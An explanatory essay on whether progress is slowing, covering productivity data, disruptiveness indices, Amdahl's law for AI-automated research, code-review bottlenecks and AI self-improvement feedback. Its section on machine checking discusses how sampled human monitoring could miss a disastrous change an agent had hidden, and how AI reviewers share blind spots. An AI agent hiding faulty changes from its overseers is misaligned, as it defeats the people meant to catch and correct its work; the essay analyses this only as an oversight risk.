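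Defenders of recent progress often say the statistics miss the benefits of free online services. Wikipedia's readers benefit a lot but pay nothing, so GDP barely reflects that benefit. The unmeasured investment behind the productivity J-curve is a separate problem, because it concerns what firms build rather than what consumers enjoy.

In "Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown" (2017), the economist Chad Syverson tested this defence on the slowdown that began around 2004. He calculated that if output per hour had kept growing at its earlier rate, the American economy would have produced nearly $3 trillion more in 2015. Unmeasured benefits would have to be about that large to explain the slowdown. Most published estimates of what people gain from free digital services were far smaller, and even the largest covered only part of the gap. He also found that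 productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they produced or used. If unmeasured digital benefits explained the slowdown, measured growth should have slowed most where people used digital technology most.

*Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* adds that the first slowdown began in 1973, long before anyone could use the web. GDP also captures some of the value of free online services, because people pay for phones and internet connections partly to use them. Other omissions make measured growth look too fast. GDP leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, whose value fell from the equivalent of about 37% of GDP in 1965 to 23% in 2017. When parents take paid jobs and buy these services, GDP rises by the full amount they spend, although some of that spending only replaces work they used to do themselves.

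Mismeasurement therefore probably explains a small part of the slowdown. Syverson's test is strong because it requires only an upper limit on the value of products such as Wikipedia and search engines, and the missing $3 trillion is well above any plausible limit. However, the test ends in 2015, so it does not cover benefits from newer technologies such as AI.

American output per hour rose by more than 2% a year on average from 2023 to 2025, compared with between 1% and 1.5% in the 2010s. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that firms were beginning to benefit from their investment in AI. He estimated productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%. Other economists expect much less from the technology. Daron Acemoglu calculated in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) that it would raise total factor productivity by no more than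 about 0.7% over ten years, far too little to notice in annual data.

It is too early to credit AI with the improvement. Productivity growth picked up in 2023, when few firms used AI for much of their work. Output per hour can also rise because companies install more equipment, including data centres, or because they hire fewer people while demand holds up. Productivity growth also varies widely from year to year. If it typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, a three-year average can easily differ from the trend by 0.9 points. At that level of variation, economists would need about nine years of data to be fairly confident that the trend had risen by one point.

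### Disruptive papers and patents

Productivity statistics reflect many things besides discovery, so some researchers measure science and invention through citations. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century, meaning less likely to replace earlier work.

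Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later papers cite a given paper. Within five years of its publication, F later papers cite it but none of its references, B cite both it and at least one of its references, and R cite only its references. Then

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant. Suppose 60 later papers cite a new method alone, 20 cite it along with older methods, and 20 cite only the older methods. The new method's score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

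The average score fell in every broad field. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an early version of the study, reports that it fell fastest at the start of the period and that the score for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Titles also became less varied and increasingly repeated word combinations from earlier titles.

If a paper has no references, B and R are both zero, so a single citation is enough to give it the maximum score of 1. That may be right for a few pioneering papers, but it is wrong if a database has lost the references.

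Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that errors in the data had produced most of the decline. Because of a bug in plotting software, the original histograms omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that had a score of 1, though the averages included them. Without these papers and patents, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked the original documents of 100 papers and 100 patents that a database listed as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

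Better record-keeping can therefore make science appear to get worse. Suppose correctly recorded papers always score 0.03 on average. If a database has lost the references for 30% of old papers but only 5% of new ones, the average falls from 0.32 to 0.08 even though science has not changed.

In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk accepted that the histograms were wrong but objected to the critics' data, which came mainly from SciSciNet, a free database. SciSciNet contained about three times as many entries without references as their own source, Web of Science. About a fifth of the works they could check were not research. The critics' sample included obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly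 for 45.

They then excluded every entry without references, as the critics recommended, and still found a decline. In SciSciNet, the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' statistical model to Web of Science and found that the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one.

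These comparisons make the remaining decline sound larger than it is. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in the score moves a paper past many others. The gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one is only about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests the index doesn't separate great work from ordinary work very well. With more than 20 million papers, almost any change would be statistically significant, so the significance that Park and colleagues stress doesn't show that the decline is large.

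Some of Park and colleagues' own figures support the critics. Papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, so they contributed 0.043 to the average score. The reported average was 0.040, which implies that the other 96% of papers averaged about zero. Some of the scores of 1 may be genuine, but a small group of papers had a large influence on the average.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that his team had refuted the criticism. VUB, the critics' university, announced that correcting the errors removed almost the entire decline, but added that this did not mean science was becoming more groundbreaking. The critics gave the published version a milder title than the 2024 version, claiming only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. That seems fair, since the original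 graphs greatly exaggerated the fall but some of it probably remains.

Longer reference lists may account for part of the remaining decline. In a 2025 study described by The Economist, Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that scores should fall automatically as scientists publish more papers and cite more work in each. In the example with a score of 0.4, suppose the paper introducing the new method had listed more references, so that 120 later papers, rather than 20, cited only those references. The score would drop to 0.2, even though just as many people had adopted the method. After adjusting for such effects, Petersen and colleagues found little change between 1995 and 2015, and perhaps a rise in the second half of that period. They did not examine the earlier decades, in which Park and his colleagues found the steepest fall.

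*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies that report how disruptiveness has changed, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent review. Many of the studies use the same databases and closely related indices, so they can share the same errors.

The studies that don't use citations are more informative, but several follow one kind of product as it ages. One found that car models became less disruptive from 2014 to 2023, and another that phone makers' first product lines were their most disruptive. An ordinary S-curve would produce both patterns. A study of Japanese woodblock prints found that disruptiveness fell overall but stayed stable within schools of artists. Wu and colleagues also list exceptions where disruptiveness rose, including fetal surgery and AI research after 2014. If young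 fields are more disruptive than old ones, the average for all of science depends partly on how often new fields appear.

### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Researchers can also measure a patent's influence from its wording, which, unlike citations, is available for very old patents. In "Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of millions of American patents. They defined a breakthrough as a patent that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They scored each patent by dividing its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. A patent with an average similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones would score 3.

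World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) says the method needs five years of patents before and after each patent it scores, so it covers 1840 to 2010. The scores agree fairly well with citations where those exist, and patents that historians consider important tend to score highly. In Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?*, Papanikolaou calls this the first direct measure that allows comparisons of technological progress across time and place, and says it correlates with productivity.

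Kelly and colleagues found three waves of breakthroughs rather than one long decline. The first came in the second half of the nineteenth century, the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and the third began around 1980 with computing and genetics. The third wave is hard to reconcile with Huebner's curve. It also began during the slow productivity growth of 1973 to 1995. Productivity growth may have stayed low because the new breakthroughs were adopted slowly, as the electric motor was, or because they were worth less to the economy than the older ones.

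The method has its own weakness because it measures the spread of words. A patent that first describes a popular new technology scores well if later inventors use the same vocabulary, even if they learned nothing from the patent. A patent for a major invention could score badly if it uses ordinary language.

Other text-based studies reach a gloomier conclusion. Wu and colleagues cite one by Bowen and colleagues, who found that the average disruptive potential of American patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. This need not contradict Kelly and colleagues, who counted the best patents, while Bowen and colleagues averaged over all of them. An increase in minor patents lowers the average even if the number of breakthroughs stays the same. The same distinction applies to papers. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 41 million papers in which the disruptive share fell from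 nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same.

### Total, per person and per researcher

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up total progress, progress per person and progress per unit of research effort, which can move in different directions over the same period. Suppose the annual number of important innovations grows by 2% a year, the population by 1% and the number of researchers by 4%. Innovations per person then grow by about 1% a year, while innovations per researcher fall by about 2%.

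The table sorts the main results in this way.

| What researchers counted | Total | Per person | Per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events on Huebner's fitted curve | Rose until about 1980 | Falling since 1873 | Probably falling faster |
| American patents | Rising | Above the 1916 peak by 2018 | Rising per research dollar, 1977–2017 |
| Highly disruptive papers | Stable since the 1960s | Falling | Falling |
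| Transistors on a chip | Rising about 35% a year, 1971–2014 | Not a useful measure | Percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold |

Cowen and Southwood's survey centers on the distinction between total progress and progress per person. They find that many per-person measures have slowed, while measures of the total usually look healthy. Ricochet's *If the Rate of Scientific Progress Is Slowing* quotes their overall conclusion that there is good and wide-ranging evidence of a slowdown in science.

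Between 1780 and 1850, British industry advanced rapidly, but the average person's income hardly rose. Total output still grew a great deal because many more people survived. Looking only at income per person would therefore have missed most of the early Industrial Revolution.

Falling progress per researcher does not rule out a singularity if research effort grows fast enough, because total progress matters most. But a steady number of breakthroughs each year, like the steady number of highly disruptive papers, would not be enough. Even if each breakthrough improved technology by a constant percentage, growth would only be exponential.

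The growth rate of world output has risen over several centuries, and Cowen and Southwood argue that it rose until the 2008 financial crisis. But the World Bank's figures show world output growing by about 5% a year in the 1960s, faster than the 3–4% that Cowen and Southwood give for recent times. Much of the recent growth also came from countries such as China and India adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of faster invention.

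## Does automating research remove the human limit or move it?

AI systems that do research could supply far more research effort than people alone can. If they did all of it, the time people need to learn a field or read its papers would no longer limit progress. But people may still choose the questions, check the answers and approve what goes into use. The human limit would then move to those jobs, and progress could go no faster than people can do them.

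The best evidence on this question comes from software, where AI systems already write most of the code at some companies and programmers' tools record almost every step of the work. AI research itself also consists largely of writing and running code.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that making one part of a computation faster helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Amdahl's law, as people now call it, also applies to research that people share with machines. If people keep a share h of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and machines do everything else m times as fast as before, then

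overall speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/m)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people still do ten days of that work. If machines do the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, 5.3 times faster than before. If machines do their part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it can never be more than ten times faster. The same limit applies to Thorstad's example of a computer program with one slow process.

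| Share of the work people keep | Speed-up if machines are 10 times faster | If they are 100 times faster | If they are instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only if people's share of the work, h, stays the same. If that share halved every year, the ceiling would double every year. The share can also go up. If checking a machine's work means people spend 20 days on each project instead of ten, the ceiling drops from tenfold to fivefold.

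Companies can also run more projects at once, because a researcher who spends ten days on each project can direct ten times as many as one who spends 100 days. As with drug trials, this produces more results but doesn't shorten a chain of experiments.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested whether faster coding leads to more finished software. They studied the activity from 2022 to 2026 of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them internal records that helped identify when each developer began using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than one from the same week, because many developers who seemed not to be using AI by then were probably using it privately.

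The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone on a task. Developers who used only autocomplete made about 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). Adding the second generation brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each step from code to finished product.

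| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the stages where people still have to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, lower than most of the estimates for the whole economy. If the two had equal weight in the earlier two-input formula, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

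The table probably exaggerates the loss. AI tools tend to write long code, so a 17-fold rise in lines doesn't mean 17 times as much useful work. Many teams also release on a schedule and can put more into each version. Even so, developers made 2.8 times as many commits and only 1.3 times as many releases, and poor measures can't entirely explain a gap that wide.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen a little in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find and try them. If people need time, their attention would limit the benefits however fast machines wrote the code. But these marketplace data leave out software that companies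 build for themselves, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's code each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the study shows what AI can do in favourable conditions.

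The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came with months of further use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% figure could be due to chance. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

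The extra code then had to pass review. The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

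This looks like a limit on attention. Both before and after the change, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If 1.5 times as many reviewers each comment on the same number of pull requests, and there are 3.1 times as many to review, the share with comments should fall from 39% to about 19%, which is close to the actual 21%.

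The company doubled its output despite the limit, because managers let machines do much of the reviewing. If a person had been required to examine every change, the company would have reached the target more slowly, or perhaps not at all. It did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weaker evidence against faults that take years to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

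Other companies report similar problems. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's data on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, so its figures deserve less weight than the study by He and colleagues.

### Agents with an open research question

Most code has to meet a known goal, whereas researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents had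 never seen the papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the results.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Both completed all the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the human graders rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

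The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious problems in the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

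On this evidence, AI systems can do most of the laboratory work, but people still have to judge which results matter and when to start again. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, had already argued that AI would transform the economy slowly. The twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that an agent's paper would deserve at least a weak acceptance. AI companies have since released several stronger models.

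AI systems do much better when a program can score the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, though the models often fail at complex debugging. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much AI progress comes from this kind of work. If most of it does, the agents' poor judgement may matter less than the two rejected papers imply.

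### The AI companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures these companies report, and a company may attract investors by saying its models are speeding up its own research.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the same bottleneck. Both percentages measure how much of the code Claude writes, and writing code is only part of the research.

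As a broader measure, Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace, which is unsurprising given Amdahl's law. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do at least half of the work. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

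People also still direct the work at OpenAI. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

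OpenAI also reported how much work its researchers now hand to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not show how many researchers the agents could replace, because people decide what needs doing and assign the agents limited parts of it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that AI is already speeding up its own development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought this was the main reason for the faster progress he had seen since about the summer of 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the same feedback in his essay "An Alien Mind", according to Willison (2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki considers the acceleration dangerous and wants companies to slow down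 voluntarily. Both men see results months before the public does. Their calls for restraint make it less likely that they are simply advertising, though warning about a powerful product can also make it sound impressive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model does more research, which improves the algorithms further. The loop strength is the ratio of each further improvement to the one that produced it. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last and progress speeds up without any extra people or computers, while below 1 each round is smaller and the effect dies out. This threshold is the same as φ = 1 in dA/dt = gA^φ, where A is the efficiency of algorithms.

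Their estimate measures capability on Epoch AI's index. In past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and doubling research effort eventually leads to roughly double the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

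The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. One doubling of efficiency would lead to a further 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, and so on, for about 2.3 doublings in total. Feedback this strong adds a lot to each improvement people make but cannot keep progress accelerating by itself.

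Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4-fold to twofold, which is only 2% to 4% a point over 16 points. But growth may have been faster recently than this average. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over just the last four points, productivity would have grown by about 19% a point, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

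The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With research effort still tripling each year, the tenfold figure would raise the loop strength to about 1.2. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it has achieved less and the loop is weaker. Their estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the loop strength is above or below 1.

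The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose a model needs two algorithms that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one eventually needed no computing power, the model would still need half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code, from broader ones that affect the economy. AI research could accelerate for a while without much change in medicine or construction.

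Some of these constraints would remain even if machines did all the research. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Having a thousand times as many ideas would be of limited use without the computers to test them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell. According to its title, limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after research is fully automated.

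The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a more general argument against a rapid takeoff in 2014. He thought building a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard. If it is four times as hard, and a machine's rate of work is proportional to its intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount each year, so progress never speeds up (the case φ = 0). But Naam had no measurement of how quickly the difficulty grows. The novelist William Hertling replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

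In September 2026, Naam argued in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" that OpenAI's models had not improved on real research tasks. Epoch's index gives him some support, because its leading score had risen only slightly faster than its earlier trend by then. This doesn't refute Amodei, since models developed after the speed-up he described would mostly not have been public yet. Amodei and Naam could also both be right about the present. A loop strength of 0.56 would mean AI was already helping to improve itself, as Amodei says, but no explosion had begun, as Naam says.

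### Can machines do the checking?

Research could stop depending on people sooner if machines also checked the work. Checking is easiest when a machine can test the result directly, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster, and harder when someone has to judge whether the result answers the right question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the graders' criticisms but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. They also rejected nearly every draft, and since both final papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

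Some companies have already decided not to wait for human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that people must remain accountable for what they approve. According to the study, too much reviewing can lead to fatigue and superficial checks, so human review does not guarantee that anyone has understood the code.

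An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second review adds nothing. Companies could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, though these models often learn from similar data.

People could instead inspect a random sample. Examining about 3,000 changes would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects one change in 1,000, whether the machines had made a million changes or a billion. A fixed number of inspectors could therefore monitor the average quality of a rapidly growing amount of work. But they would probably miss a single disastrous change, especially if an agent had hidden it. They would also find many faults only after the changes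 were in use.

People would have to stop approving each change and set general goals and rules instead. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people still control the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each piece of work could then get at most 1% of the human time it takes now, or 0.1% in the larger case. People can choose goals in that time, but they can't read everything the machines do to reach them, so they might notice a badly chosen goal only after the machines had done a great deal of work towards it.

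The competition that makes pauses difficult would also push companies to keep reducing the share of work done by people. A company where people do 10% of the work could fall far behind one where they do 1%, unless both have to follow the same rules.

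## How to tell a human-limited slowdown from an ordinary plateau

A human-limited slowdown and an ordinary plateau can look alike on a chart for years, so telling them apart takes evidence about causes as well as a fitted curve. Single technologies often level off for reasons of their own. Sailing ships, steam engines and propeller aircraft all improved quickly and then slowly, and their slowdowns can be explained without human limits. If AI progress slowed in a year when people were struggling to check what machines produced, the difficulty of checking would not necessarily be the cause.

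### Every exponential as an early S-curve

Modis denies that any natural growth process is truly exponential. In his view, whatever looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, so every trend will level off and people can only disagree about when. He writes the curve as

X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which X reaches half of it, and α is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and X is almost exactly the exponential Me^(α(t − t₀)). If p is the share of the ceiling that X has reached, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p).

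| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap between the exponential and the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Modis considers a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve too large to overlook. The gap becomes that large only when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, so a trend can look exponential until it has about a sevenfold increase left.

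Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, also argues that a process below 10% of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by rabbits. A trend that looks exponential and already affects society seriously would therefore have a seven- to tenfold increase left, which he thinks is too little for a singularity.

The 13% figure is correct, but it gives only a minimum for the remaining growth. A trend with no visible gap could be at 13% of its ceiling or at 0.001%. The conclusion therefore depends on the 10% rule, and computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's 486 processor had 1.2 million transistors in 1989, when personal computers were already changing office work. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, over 75,000 times as many.

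Early data can't show where the ceiling M is, because doubling M and moving the midpoint t₀ later by the right amount leaves the early curve almost unchanged. When a trend has reached a level of 5, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is about 5% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 is 0.5% below. The population estimates von Foerster used had a typical error of 7%, which would hide the difference.

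Modis's own work on population shows how much an S-curve's ceiling can depend on the period it is fitted to. His curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off at roughly ten billion people. His curve for the data since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. He gives the second figure an error of up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is more than 40 times the first ceiling.

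### How the forecasts of 2012 turned out

Modis forecast several ceilings in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and enough time has passed to score them.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | Already at a ceiling of 72% of the population | Over 90% by the early 2020s |
| Internet users, European Union | Not much above 67% | About 90% by the early 2020s |
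| Internet users, other countries | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | About 60% by 2022 |
| Transistors per chip | Less than eight times the 2012 level | About 30 times by 2023 |
| American GDP | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, up from under 2% in the previous 11 years |

Modis's internet forecast failed badly. He expected poorer countries to need about a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve began, but mobile phones brought their people online without a pause. He was closer on chips, since the pace has slowed a little. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors. The rise to 92 billion in 11 years means the count doubled about every two and a quarter years instead of every two, which is still far from a plateau.

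Modis was right that a single exponential fits American GDP poorly, because percentage growth has been lower since 2000 than in most of the twentieth century. But a falling percentage rate doesn't imply a ceiling, since some curves with falling rates keep rising without limit. If GDP had passed the midpoint of an S-curve, its yearly increase in dollars would also have been shrinking, but that increase has grown.

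He also treated shrinking product lifetimes as a sign that a product line was nearing its end. Windows Vista and Windows 7 each lasted a little over half as long as Windows XP, so he judged the Windows line 69% to 80% finished. Windows 10 then lasted six years, longer than XP.

Modis's broadest forecast used 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. An exponential fitted to the change each one brought predicted new milestones around 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later treated the absence of the milestones predicted by the exponential as evidence against it. He suggested that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2022) kept both logistic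 dates.

Modis has since revised his forecasts. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) classifies AI as a milestone that has already happened, about as important as the internet, and forecasts the next one around 2050–2052. By that count, the AI milestone came well before the date the logistic curve predicted, but after the first date the exponential predicted. The result depends heavily on what Modis considers a milestone. He admitted in 2012 that recent events may seem crowded together simply because people remember them better.

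### When one S-curve follows another

Modis agrees with Kurzweil that new S-curves follow old ones, but argues that slow periods separate them and that the whole series forms a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four such phases over three centuries. LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes the same pattern in fundamental physics, where discovery was fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century.

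A successor can also arrive after a series seems nearly complete. Modis cited American oil as a process that had closely followed an S-curve. Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) analyzes how a technology improves when its performance is the product of several components, each with its own S-curve. Suppose three components each initially grow by 20% a year. Performance then grows by 73% a year, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Growth falls to 44% when one component levels off, to 20% when the second does, and to zero when the third does.

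Growth made up of a fixed set of S-curves slows in stages as each one flattens. Steady exponential growth requires a new S-curve to start whenever an old one levels off, so Kurzweil's argument depends on a continuing supply of inventions, while Modis's depends on that supply running out. The fitted curve can't show which of them is right, because the data contain no sign of the next invention until it exists.

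### How large a deviation counts as a break

A trend may also seem to slow when it has only had a few bad years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far technologies normally stray from their trends. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks persist and add up.

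A forecaster who estimates μ and K from m past yearly changes, and then forecasts τ years ahead, should expect a squared error of

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the last bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from small errors in the estimated average, which matter more in longer forecasts. The middle factor accounts for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 when the record is long.

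Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years from past dates, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

The transistor data cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The natural log of cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, which is a drop of about 39%, and K was 0.24. The ten-year forecast is therefore that the log of cost will fall by 5.0, a 148-fold drop in cost. The formula gives a squared error of 0.24² × 36/34 × (10 + 100/37), or about 0.77, so the typical error in the log is 0.88.

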